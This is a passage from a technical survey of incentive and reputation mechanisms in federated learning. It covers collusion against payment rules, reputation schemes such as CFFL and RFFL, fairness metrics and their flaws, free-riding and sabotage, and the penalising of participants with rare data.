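Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, if one participant in a group of ten enlarges its update, it pays the full charge. If five enlarge theirs by the same amount, each pays five ninths of that charge, because each receives a share of the others' payments. If all ten do, nobody pays anything extra.

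The penalty on distance from the average is easier to defeat, because participants who agree on a false value pull the average towards it. Dorner and colleagues expect their penalty to withstand small groups of colluders but not large ones. Suppose that a share $f$ of ten participants all shift their reports by the same amount and later subtract the effect from the average, while the others are honest. In their model, colluding doesn't benefit them as long as $C$ is above $f^2/(1-2f)$.

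| Colluders among ten participants | $C$ needed to deter them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | No value is enough |

A server that sets $C$ just high enough to deter one cheater can't deter two who cooperate. Deterring four requires a $C$ 64 times as high, and honest participants with unusual data would pay 64 times as much. If six of the ten participants collude, the average is closer to the false value than to the true one, so the four honest participants pay the six colluders.

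Simulations give similar results. When Dorner and colleagues let two thirds of participants add noise, that group's payments rose more slowly than a dishonest minority's, because part of what each cheat paid went to other cheats. Chen and Wang had two of five participants distort their gradients at the same time. Large enough payments still made honesty the best choice for both, but they were a minority and chose distortions that served their own interests, without trying to get around the payment rule.

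The method of Witt and colleagues works only if most participants are honest. Two participants who both reverse all their answers agree as often as two honest ones, and earn the same 0.18. With random pairing, if 30% of participants reverse their answers, an honest one scores 0.07 on average and a dishonest one −0.07. At 50% both average zero, and above that dishonest participants score higher. Witt and colleagues accept this limit because no method without access to the truth can tell an honest minority from a dishonest one.

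A mechanism would be safer if honesty were each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Clinton, Chen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any such mechanism leaves each participant with at least half the total cost it would have alone, however many join. Honest pooling among 100 participants with equal costs would reduce that cost to a tenth of what it would be alone. The same limit applies to any mechanism that guarantees participants will never be worse off than alone, however the others behave. To get most of the benefit of a large collaboration, a participant therefore has to accept some risk that the others will lie.

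## How does reputation-based weighting work, and what has it achieved in tests?

The rules in the last section judge each update separately. Reputation schemes also take past rounds into account by keeping a running score for every participant, and most follow the same loop in each round:

1. The server scores each update, for example by testing it or comparing it with the others.
2. It blends the new score with the participant's past reputation, so that one bad round doesn't ruin a good record.
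3. It uses the reputation to weight the participant's update in the average, to decide how much of the average to send back, or both.
4. It drops participants whose reputation falls below a cut-off.

Participant $i$'s reputation in round $t$ is usually $r_i^{(t)} = \alpha\, r_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, s_i^{(t)}$, where $s_i^{(t)}$ is the new score. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a score's influence halves after about 14 rounds.

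Reputation-based weighting usually aims for collaborative fairness, the principle that participants who contribute more should receive better models. Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, give the example of banks that build a credit-score model together. A large bank may refuse to take part if smaller rivals could use the same model to win its customers.

### Scores from a test set

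The scheme of Lyu and colleagues, CFFL, needs a server with labelled examples of its own. In each round, the server tests every participant's updated model on them. If participant $j$'s model has accuracy $a_j$, its score is

$$\sinh\left(5\,\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}\right).$$

The function sinh rises more and more steeply, which is meant to separate good participants from mediocre ones. The server blends the score into the participant's reputation $c_j$, rescales all reputations to add up to one, and removes anyone with less than a third of an equal share (a sixth in some tests). It then sends participant $j$ only the largest entries of the combined update. When participants hold different amounts of data $n_j$, the fraction of entries that $j$ receives is

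$$\frac{c_j}{\max_k c_k}\cdot\frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k}.$$

Reputation has little effect here. With ten participants, the input to sinh averages 0.5, where the curve is almost a straight line. If the average accuracy is 89%, participants at 85% and 93% get scores that differ by only about 9%. The amounts of data they hold often differ severalfold, so the data factor mostly determines what an honest participant receives.

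### Scores from agreement with the group

Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, propose a scheme called RFFL that needs no test set. The server rescales every update $u_i$ to the same length and averages them, with reputations as weights, to get a combined update $u$. A participant's score is the cosine similarity between the two,

$$s_i = \frac{u_i \cdot u}{\|u_i\|\,\|u\|},$$

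which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The server uses $\alpha = 0.95$ and permanently removes participants whose reputation falls below $1/(3N)$. Everyone else gets a share of the combined update's entries in proportion to their reputation, and the participant with the highest reputation gets all of them.

Reputation in RFFL therefore measures agreement with the combined update, and a low reputation leads to lower scores. Suppose two participants always send the update $(1, 0)$ and a third always sends $(0, 1)$. If their reputations start out equal, the combined update points along $(2, 1)$ and the scores are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. The third participant's reputation falls a little, so its update counts for less, the combined update moves further away from it, and its next score is lower. After about 25 rounds the server removes it, even if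 it was honest throughout.

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, interpret the same cosine as an estimate of a Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution. They define the value of any group's combined update as its cosine similarity to the combined update of all participants. Exact Shapley values are slow to calculate, so the server uses each participant's own cosine instead. In the example above, the exact Shapley values are 0.399, 0.399 and 0.202, close to the cosines, which are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to one. With ten participants on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the scoring took about 5 seconds, while a method that calculated Shapley values from test accuracy took more than three hours.

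Their scheme has no cut-off. Low scorers stay, but receive a sparser update in which the server has set the smallest entries to zero. If the model has $D$ weights, participant $i$ receives

$$q_i = D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

entries. Xu and colleagues tried this on five participants with 600 digits each, three of whom had some wrong labels.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Average score | Entries set to zero |
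|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.342 | 1.1% |
| 0% | 0.331 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% |

Raising the setting $\beta$, called altruism, gives low scorers more of the update, and an infinite $\beta$ gives everyone the full update. The tests used only values from 1 to 2, and the choice within that range makes little difference. At the average scores in the table, the worst participant would get 13% of the update's entries with $\beta = 1$ and 14% with $\beta = 2$. Guaranteeing it half would take a $\beta$ of about 13.

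### Measuring collaborative fairness

All three papers measure success by the Pearson correlation between contributions and rewards. The contribution $x_i$ is the accuracy of the model that participant $i$ trains alone, and the reward $y_i$ is the accuracy of the model it ends up with:

$$\rho = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

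Xu and Lyu illustrate the fairness score with contributions of 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score 100 because they are exactly proportional to the contributions, while rewards of 2, 3 and 4 score 91 because they are in the right order but not proportional.

The correlation does not measure how good the rewards are. Training alone would score a perfect 100, because the two lists would be identical, and a scheme that left every participant ten points worse off than training alone would also score 100.

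The measure is also undefined when everyone gets the same model, as in ordinary federated averaging. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by having participants upload and download in turn, which leaves tiny differences between their models, so the baseline's score depends largely on chance. Other measures give higher scores to the opposite outcome. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) also describes Jain's index, which is highest when all participants have the same loss.

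### Results from 2020 and 2021

The table shows results for ten participants with either unequal amounts of data or unequal numbers of categories. Each cell gives the participants' average accuracy, then the fairness score. Federated averaging has two fairness scores because RFFL's paper and the gradient-reward paper each report one for the same setting.

| Method | Digits, unequal amounts | Digits, unequal categories | CIFAR-10, unequal amounts | CIFAR-10, unequal categories |
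|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 88% | 53% | 43% | 31% |
| Federated averaging | 92%, 77 or 55 | 53%, 65 or 24 | 47%, 41 or 97 | 32%, 79 or 99 |
| CFFL | 85%, 92 | 34%, 81 | 35%, 73 | 22%, 81 |
| RFFL | 95%, 98 | 73%, 100 | 59%, 99 | 35%, 100 |
| Gradient rewards | 94%, 96 | 74%, 95 | 60%, 99 | 35%, 100 |

The two papers share their first two authors and report the same accuracies for federated averaging, but on CIFAR-10 with unequal amounts of data, one reports a fairness score of 41 for it and the other 97. If a reputation scheme scores higher on fairness than this baseline, that is therefore only weak evidence that the scheme is fairer.

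CFFL scored between 73 and 92 for fairness but left the average participant worse off than it would be alone. The original CFFL paper instead reported that every participant gained, though the best participant gained less than half as much as it did with federated averaging. With ten participants, the best one's accuracy on digits was 90.9% alone, 93.0% with CFFL and 95.3% with federated averaging, and the proportions were about the same with five and with twenty. When the task was to predict income from census records, CFFL raised the best participant's accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

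The accuracies of RFFL and gradient rewards look much better than those of ordinary federated averaging, but that baseline may have been weak. Federated averaging gives everyone the same model, so all participants should have the same accuracy on a common test set. But in the test with unequal categories of digits, the participants' average accuracy was 53% and the highest was 93%. The papers probably measured each participant's copy after further training on its own data.

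### Free-riders and saboteurs

Xu and Lyu added two free-riders, who sent random numbers, to ten honest participants with equal shares of the digits. RFFL removed both within five rounds. The honest participants reached accuracies of 91 to 94%, compared with 97% under federated averaging. Random numbers with an average of zero mostly cancel out, so the free-riders did the shared model little harm. Federated averaging still reached 97% with eleven free-riders.

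RFFL's advantage here is that free-riders don't get the model. It did protect accuracy against saboteurs. When two participants multiplied their updates by −100, federated averaging's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, while RFFL's stayed between 92% and 94%. Rescaling every update to the same length removes most of this attack's force even before reputations are applied.

The protection depends on honest participants being the majority. Xu and Lyu also tested participants who labelled every 1 as a 7. When ten of them joined five honest participants, the honest ones lost their reputation because they disagreed with the group, and the server removed them. They then trained alone, where the attack couldn't affect them. RFFL's accuracy of 93.5% with eleven such attackers and ten honest participants is therefore probably due in large part to honest participants training alone.

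### Later schemes

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, retested the older schemes on data whose input features differ between participants. They used images of clothing and CIFAR-10 with ten simulated participants. They also used 259,480 patient records to predict pancreatic cancer, with each US state as a participant. The table gives fairness scores and average accuracy. FedAVE scores participants on a validation set, and FedSAC gives them parts of the model according to how well they do alone.

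| Method | Clothing, unequal amounts | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 86.3% | 70.4% |
| Federated averaging | 45, 91.2% | −13, 70.1% |
| CFFL | 34, 87.8% | 53, 69.6% |
| Gradient rewards | 38, 91.2% | 46, 69.3% |
| FedAVE | 21, 89.4% | 38, 69.2% |
| FedSAC | 28, 89.5% | 71, 68.3% |
| FedAKD (new) | 71, 93.5% | 78, 71.2% |

The fairness scores are far below the scores in the 90s that the original papers reported, and they vary a lot between runs. CFFL scored 46 for unequal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, with a standard deviation of 31. In six of the ten image settings, plain federated averaging scored higher for fairness than all four older schemes. On patient records, all four left the average state worse off than training alone. The comparison comes from the designers of a competing method, who had less reason to tune the older schemes carefully, but the gap is large.

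FedAKD, the method that did best, does not use reputation. Each participant trains its own model with the shared model as a teacher, then uses its own model to teach a copy of the shared one, but only on examples its own model classifies correctly. The server averages these copies, weighted by each participant's amount of data. Participants with better data end up with better models because they keep their own. This personalisation suits a measure that compares each participant's final model with the one it would train alone.

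*Aequa* (2025) separates the reward from the training. Participants jointly train one network whose accuracy falls only gradually as the server reduces its width. After training, the server gives each participant a version whose width depends on their contribution. The shared model can therefore learn from everyone's full updates, and the server can change how it measures contribution without retraining.

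Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, return to giving everyone the same model and use weights to correct for unequal participation. A participant's weight is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{f_i}\right)^{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\rho_i}},$$

where $f_i$ is the share of recent rounds it took part in and $\rho_i$ measures how closely its internal representation of the data matches the group's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative, and on clothing images 89.1% against 88.4%. Mukhtiar and colleagues measure fairness by how close the participants' models are to the shared one. They didn't test CFFL, RFFL or gradient rewards, so the results don't show whether their weights work better than those of earlier schemes.

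Several other designs from 2026 combine reputation with defences against sabotage:

- *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) weights each update by the amount of data times the participant's reputation.
- *Secure-CHG* (2026) combines trust and contribution into one weight, sets negative weights to zero, and skips the round if nobody has a positive one.
- *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases reputation on how often a filter for outlying updates accepts the participant's work.
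- *FLAI Protocol* (2026) has participants evaluate each other, and multiplies the result by past reputation, the amount of data, promptness and coverage.

The server can also use reputation to choose which participants to invite. The classic approach is Beta reputation, which estimates the probability that a participant's next update will be good. After $s$ good updates and $f$ bad ones, the estimate is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a participant with eight good updates and two bad ones has 0.75. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* bases 30% of its selection score on reputation and the rest on hardware, current workload and network speed. A machine with zero reputation but full marks on the other factors would score 0.70, ahead of one with a perfect reputation and 0.5 on the other factors, which would score 0.65.

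### Do participants gain by joining?

The theorem behind gradient rewards only compares participants with each other. Late in training, a participant whose reputation is at least as high as another's will have a loss no higher than the other's, provided its model was also closer to the server's by a certain margin. The theorem does not compare either loss with the loss from training alone, and Xu and colleagues assume that everyone is honest. Nor does the theorem establish an incentive to contribute more, whereas accuracy shaping makes contributing an equilibrium.

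Strictly proportional rewards can drive participants away. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, discuss two participants whose Shapley values are 5 and 3. They would have these values if, for example, their own models were worth 7 and 5 and the pooled model were worth 8. If the first participant gets the pooled model, proportional fairness gives the second a model worth $8 \times 3/5 = 4.8$, which is less than its own, so it would rather train alone.

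Sim and colleagues solve this by raising the Shapley values to a power $\rho$ below 1, which brings the rewards closer together. With $\rho = 0.5$, the second participant's model is worth 6.2, and any $\rho$ up to 0.92 is enough to keep that participant in the collaboration. To choose $\rho$, the server has to know what each participant's data are worth alone. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the same incentive and fairness properties but credits participants for proportional improvements, so doubling a weak group's value counts for more than adding a slightly larger amount to a strong group's.

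Weaker participants may find the terms unattractive even when they gain something. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, observed that rewarding participants in proportion to their contributions makes the rich richer, which discourages those with fewer resources. Their method estimates contributions in an early phase, then rewards participants accordingly while aiming for equality in the long run.

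*CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) aims to give every participant a positive gain. Participants exchange models without a server and choose whom to work with. In the experiments, all participants gained, even with very uneven data. The theory covers only two participants who each estimate a mean, and shows that the method beats federated averaging when the two differ a lot.

### Gaming the score

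Witt and colleagues point out that if rewards depend on what participants report about their data or accuracy, a selfish participant will report the best possible figures and skip the training. Several reputation schemes rely on such reports. In CFFL, the amount of data determines how much of the combined update a participant gets back. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, a participant can offset a halved reputation by claiming twice as much data. *FLAI Protocol* uses the logarithm of the amount, so claiming 1,000 examples instead of 100 raises the score by only about half. It also limits how many peers each participant evaluates and periodically changes those peers, so that friends can't keep inflating each other's scores. In addition, it runs consistency checks on secure hardware.

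Participants can game CoRe-Fed's weights by skipping rounds. With $\gamma = 2$, a participant that took part in one of the last five rounds gets 25 times the weight of an equally well-matched one that took part in all five. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which gave slightly better accuracy, it gets 2.2 times the weight. Under beta reputation, a participant with one good update and five bad ones has a reputation of 0.25, and can double it by registering under a new name.

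Schemes based on agreement are harder to cheat by exaggerating. RFFL rescales every update to the same length, so tripling a gradient has no effect. But in the example with three participants, the two who always agree could be one participant with two accounts, which would let it push out the third. Free-riders could also do better than sending random numbers, which are almost certain to be unrelated to the combined update. A free-rider that sent back the previous round's combined update would probably look much more like a contributor, but neither CFFL's nor RFFL's free-rider tests include this strategy.

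*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* defines metric gaming as a change of strategy that raises the measured score without making the model better for the people it is meant to serve. The "price of gaming" is the share of welfare that this destroys. If welfare is 0.90 when everyone behaves well and 0.81 when participants game the score, the price is 10%. The paper's "manipulability index" compares how much a participant can raise the score with how much it improves welfare by doing so. The index is zero only if nobody can raise the score, even by honest improvement, so a useful reputation scheme can't have an index of zero.

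The paper also considers how severe sanctions should be. Sanctions that are too weak leave gaming profitable, and sanctions that are too strong deter useful cooperation that happens to trigger an alarm. The paper claims to prove that the smallest sanction that stops gaming never exceeds the largest one that still leaves cooperation worthwhile, but the proof assumes this. Suppose gaming is worth 10 to a participant, useful cooperation is worth 2, and each triggers one violation on average. Stopping the gaming takes a sanction of at least 10 per violation, but any sanction above 2 ends the cooperation. The server would have to improve its detection before any sanction could work.

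## Is reputation-based weighting fair?

Supporters of reputation schemes argue that giving every participant the same model is unfair to the strongest contributors and will drive them away. Xu and Lyu give the example of clinical trials, whose data take a lot of time and money to collect. Research groups may pool such data while still competing with each other. If they all receive the same model, the group that spent the most gets no more than the group that spent the least, and has less reason to spend as much next time. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* makes the same case for firms, which won't risk losing their competitive edge by giving away data they paid for.

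Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, acknowledge this danger and also describe the opposite one. Servers that favour strong contributors leave out weaker ones, who get no reward and may quit. The model may then work badly on the kinds of data that only they had.

It is hard to judge from Xu and Lyu's tests how many strong contributors would leave, because the simulated participants cannot leave. The argument also has a gap. Models can be copied without loss, so giving a weak participant a worse one does not improve the strong participant's. It helps the strong participant only if the two are rivals, or if the prospect of a worse model makes the others contribute more. Under accuracy shaping, the server only has to threaten to give out worse models, whereas under RFFL it gives them in every round to everyone below the top score.

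### Unusual data can look like bad data

In the earlier stylised case, participants 1 and 2 always send the gradient (1, 0) and participant 3 always sends (0, 1). All three are honest, and participant 3 may differ because it treats patients with a rare disease that the other two never see. Suppose the server keeps no record of past reputation, starts with equal weights, and then weights each gradient in proportion to its cosine similarity with the last weighted average.

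Participant 3's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.20, then to 0.11 and 0.06, and is $1/(2^{k+1}+1)$ after $k$ rounds. Participant 3 loses influence only because the other two outnumber it, and its score would be the same if its data were worthless.

Real participants usually have something in common. If participant 3's gradient has cosine similarity $c$ with the others', its weight $w$ settles where $(1-c)w^2-(1+2c)w+c=0$.

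| Similarity to the other two | Participant 3's final weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 |

Moderate differences therefore reduce a participant's influence only slightly, and only a very unusual participant loses most of it. But that participant may have information that no other participant has.

Averaging with past reputation slows the decline, so RFFL takes about 25 rounds to remove participant 3. Without this averaging, its weight would fall below the same cut-off in three rounds. Xu and Lyu trained for 60 rounds on digits and 200 on CIFAR-10, so 25 rounds is well within a training run. A long memory protects a participant from a few unlucky rounds but not from a lasting difference, because the weights stop moving only when each participant's new score matches its old share. Participant 3 has no similarity, so its weight stops moving only at zero.

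Few experiments measure this directly. Xu and Lyu tested participants who held between one and ten kinds of digit, and the average participant gained a lot. However, one participant had all ten kinds, so those with few kinds held no digit that everyone else lacked. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* tracked average reputations over time. The gap between honest participants and attackers was about 0.61 with one outlier filter and 0.57 with another, but these averages could hide an honest participant whose reputation had collapsed.

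*OpenCLAW-Nexus* provides some evidence in favour of reputation. With no attackers present, its weighting beat federated averaging by 4.7 points of overall accuracy when participants' data were very different, and by about 2 points when they were mildly different. This suggests that reputation need not hurt the model when data differ, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the participants with the rarest data gained or lost.

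*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. It uses "heroes" to mean honest participants with rare and valuable data, and describes a "Hero Penalty" in which defences against sabotage treat them as attackers. It scores each method by the chance that the method assigns a hero a higher value than an ordinary honest participant, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

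| Method | Handwriting, 500 participants | Chest X-rays, 100 simulated hospitals | Forum posts, 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.61 | – | 0.45 |
| Krum (an outlier filter) | 0.32 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean (an outlier filter) | – | 0.36 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The outlier filters did worse than guessing, tending to rank heroes below ordinary participants. Cosine similarity was close to guessing. The exact figures deserve some caution, because cosine similarity's hero score, rank correlation and average error are the same to three decimals on handwriting and on a separate set of photographs.

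### Scores that reward what the others lack

Agreement with the group is only one way to score a contribution, and it conflicts with the principle that supporters of reputation appeal to. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* requires that participants get better models when their data add more to the others' data. A small but distinct dataset can then be worth a lot, and a large one is worth less if others hold similar data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) also lowers the reward for redundant data.

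We can apply both principles to the three participants above. Suppose each holds one example, and the server values a group's data by how much they reduce uncertainty about the model's two weights. If the server starts with prior knowledge equivalent to one example about each weight, the value of a group with $a$ common examples and $b$ rare ones is proportional to $\ln(1+a)+\ln(1+b)$. Shapley values divide the total as follows.

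| Participant | Share by similarity to the group | Share by information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 20% | 39% |

With ten examples each, participant 3's share by information would be 44%. The ranking is the reverse of the one that cosine similarity gives.

However, the information is valuable to whoever wants a model that works for everybody. But participants 1 and 2 never see the rare disease, so participant 3's data do not reduce their local losses, and they may not want to reward participant 3. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023) study this conflict in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*. Their example is a group of national cancer registries that pool data on rare cancers, each with a duty to put its own population first. Each participant chooses how many examples to collect from each group of patients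 it can reach, and wants an accurate model for those patients at a low cost.

Huang and colleagues measure information by the determinant of a matrix that records how much the data reveal about each direction of the model, a standard criterion in the design of experiments. If all participants use this criterion and have the same cost per example, self-interest leads them to collect the mix of data that is best for the whole population. Huang and colleagues show that four other standard criteria don't have this property. Even with the determinant, participants collect too little in total, and a participant collects nothing if another covers its patients thoroughly enough.

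Under their remedy, the server asks each participant for a set amount of each kind of data and penalises shortfalls. If a participant cares about $r$ directions of the model, each example costs it $c$, and it delivers $d$ too few, the server trains that participant's model on a fraction $e^{-cd/r}$ of the data. With $r=2$, $c=0.01$ and 40 missing examples, that is about 82%. The penalty exactly cancels the 0.40 the participant saved, and the participant also loses the benefit of the missing examples, so it does best to deliver what the server asked for.

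This rule never compares a participant with the majority, and no participant ends up worse off than under its outside option. But the server asks for as much as participants will tolerate, so they keep none of the gain, as under accuracy shaping. The theory covers only linear models, and the server must know which kinds of data each participant can collect.

Two other methods use a labelled test set that belongs to the server. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) observed that Shapley values based on test performance seem to undervalue "Mavericks", participants that own a category of data almost exclusively. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Yang, Jarin and colleagues, 2024) found the same with five participants, one of which had all the examples of one digit. Accuracy was higher with the Maverick, but the Maverick received a considerably lower average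 reward than the others.

To solve this, Yang and colleagues calculate a separate Shapley value for each category and give more weight to categories on which the model is less accurate. The weight of category $k$ is proportional to $e^{(1-a_k)/T}$, where $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on it. If the model recognises nine digits 95% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time, the tenth gets 19% of the weight with $T=1$ and 83% with $T=0.2$. The Maverick's reward rises with this weight and falls as the model learns the rare digit.

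Cheng and colleagues first group participants with similar updates and estimate each group's Shapley value from how much it lowers the loss on the test set. They then divide the group's credit among its members. A member gets nothing if its update doesn't point in a direction that lowers the loss. Otherwise, its share rises exponentially with how well its update aligns with that direction. At their settings, a member whose alignment is 0.25 higher than another's gets 148 times the reward.

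Such steep rewards make the choice of test set very important. If no test patient has participant 3's rare disease, that participant's gradient is unrelated to the direction that lowers the test loss, so the participant gets nothing. Participants may also disagree about the test set. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* describes two private hospitals that want accurate diabetes predictions, one for women and the other for young patients. Any mix of test patients favours one of them.

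Even with an agreed test set, the server has to choose what to measure. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored participants on how much they helped the model tolerate noisy data, resist deliberately misleading inputs and treat demographic groups equally. These contributions were largely independent, and no participant was best on all three. A hospital could therefore rank high on one score and low on another with the same data.

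Rewarding rarity also lets a saboteur try to gain weight by imitating rare participants. Yang and colleagues note that attackers could pose as Mavericks but do not solve this problem. When Cheng and colleagues tested attackers who knew the scoring rule and imitated heroes, the chance that the method ranked an attacker below an honest participant fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Cheng and colleagues make no claim about whether honest updates are an equilibrium.

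All of these methods except Huang and colleagues' need some access to each participant's update, so they conflict with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Ostman, 2026) proposes two scores that work with secure aggregation. One is harder to manipulate because it leaves out participants' evaluations of themselves.

### A perfect fairness score can leave everyone worse off

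The correlation usually used to measure collaborative fairness does not depend on the level of the rewards. Suppose three participants would reach accuracies of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 alone, 0.80 in any pair, and 0.90 all together.

| Arrangement | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 100 |
| A scheme that harms everyone | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 100 |
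| In proportion to Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Nearly equal models | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87 |
| The pooled model for all | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined |

The second arrangement gets a perfect score even though every participant would do better alone. Nearly equal models are at least as good for every participant as any arrangement that scores 100. So a server that used this score to choose a scheme would make two participants worse off and nobody better off.

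A floor solves the worst part of the problem. In the schemes that scale Shapley values, participant $i$ gets a model worth

$$r_i = v_N\left(\frac{\varphi_i}{\max_k \varphi_k}\right)^{\rho},$$

where $v_N$ is the value of the pooled model and $\varphi_i$ is the participant's Shapley value. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) gives the condition under which nobody falls below its outside option $v_i$, which is that $\rho$ is positive and at most the smallest value of $\log(v_i/v_N)/\log(\varphi_i/\max_k\varphi_k)$ over the participants. In the example, the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 and the limit is 1.75, so even fully proportional rewards ($\rho=1$) are safe.

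The floor leaves a wide range of choices for $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ makes the models more equal and raises the participants' total benefit, since nobody's model gets worse. A server operator who cared only about the present participants and their models would therefore make $\rho$ as small as possible. Only rivalry or the effect on future contributions can justify a larger $\rho$, and the operator should be able to say which applies.

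Participants can also protect themselves by training a separate model on their own data and using whichever model is better. This means training twice, and they still pay the legal and staff costs of joining.

### Equal, worst-off first or proportional

Besides proportional rewards, fairness could mean equal accuracy for everyone, or making the worst-off participant's model as good as possible, then the next worst-off participant's, and so on. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) compares equality with proportionality in a hospital setting, where proportional fairness means that a hospital with $c$ times as much data has $1/c$ of the error.

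In one of their examples, one hospital has 6 measurements and another has 20, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before. The table applies their formulas to each standard. In the last two rows, the server can give each hospital its own mixture of the two estimates, or a deliberately worse one.

| Standard | Small hospital's error | Large hospital's error | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1.67 | 0.50 | – |
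| One pooled model, weighted by data | 1.57 | 0.49 | Both |
| Equal errors from one model | 1.04 | 1.04 | Only the small hospital |
| Worst-off first, separate models | 1.00 | 0.44 | Both |
| Proportional, separate models | 1.47 | 0.44 | Both |

Equality doubles the large hospital's error, so it would leave and the small hospital's error would return to 1.67. Putting the worst-off first has the same result if there can be only one model, but if each hospital can have its own, the large hospital also gets the best model it could have. The proportional rule gives the large hospital the same error of 0.44 but makes the small hospital's error about 50% higher than necessary.

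A large hospital that does not care about the small one's error would therefore have no reason to prefer the proportional rule, but a large bank competing with a small one might. When each participant trains alone, the small one's error is 3.3 times the large one's. The proportional rule preserves this ratio, while worst-off first lowers it to 2.3, so a bank that earns its profits from that lead could refuse to join under worst-off first.

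The small hospital also has a reason to collect more data without any reward rule, because its own measurements are the most useful for its own patients. If it collected 20 measurements instead of 6, its error with separate models would fall from 1.00 to 0.42. The incentive argument for proportional rewards is therefore strongest when participants' data are interchangeable, which is also when unusual data are not a concern.

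Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best separate models never give a smaller participant more than its proportional error. One pooled model can, but then at least one member would rather train alone. If the large hospital had 40 measurements, it would have 6.7 times as much data as the small one, but the small one's error would be 6.9 times as high, and both would do better alone. So in any group that everyone wants to be in, small participants do at least as well as they would under strict proportionality, even without a reputation scheme.

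### Little effort or few resources

The right standard depends partly on why a participant contributes little. Donahue and Kleinberg describe two hospitals, one with less data than the other. Equality seems fairer if the hospital with less data has few resources, but rewarding the other hospital seems fairer if the one with less data has put less effort into collecting it. A score based on data or updates is the same in both cases.

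Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that the field has mostly ignored this difference. They reviewed 121 papers on bias and fairness published up to the end of 2024, of which 26 were about collaborative fairness. Five of the 26 were grounded in a real use, and only one ran experiments on data relevant to its application. They object that these schemes protect the system from free-riders but don't protect the people it serves. When a scheme deliberately gives a hospital a worse model, it harms patients who had no say in how much data the hospital contributed.

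The review also describes a feedback loop. A participant with rare or minority data gets a low score, receives a worse model or leaves, and the next model represents its kind of data even less. The review critiques the literature and does not measure how often this happens. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that records from underrepresented groups, such as people with many children, often had lower Shapley values, though it measured individual records rather than participants. A method designed to keep categories balanced could also undervalue some groups.

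Taik and colleagues concede that rewards for contribution may seem reasonable between parties with similar power, such as companies. This is the strongest reply to their objection, because most reputation schemes are meant for institutions with staff to negotiate contracts. But similar power doesn't remove the problem of unusual data. In their example of banks that train a fraud detector together, a bank that serves a minority population could be as rich as the others and still get a low score.

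Lin and colleagues offer a compromise for weaker participants, in which those that contribute more receive the latest model more often. A participant that gets it in half of the rounds has a copy that is one round old on average, and one that gets it in a tenth of them has a copy nine rounds old. Everyone's model still converges to the same optimum, so a wrongly low score delays a participant but doesn't reduce its final accuracy. An "equalising coefficient" sets the size of the delays. Lin and colleagues estimate contribution by agreement with the group, so their method probably still ranks unusual participants too low.

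A server can later correct a delay or a lowered weight, but not a permanent removal. *PoCQ* (2026), a security design for medical data, points out that a server that permanently removes an honest participant also permanently loses that participant's data. It therefore allows permanent removal only on evidence that no honest participant could produce, and never on statistical evidence, such as an update that looks unlike the others.

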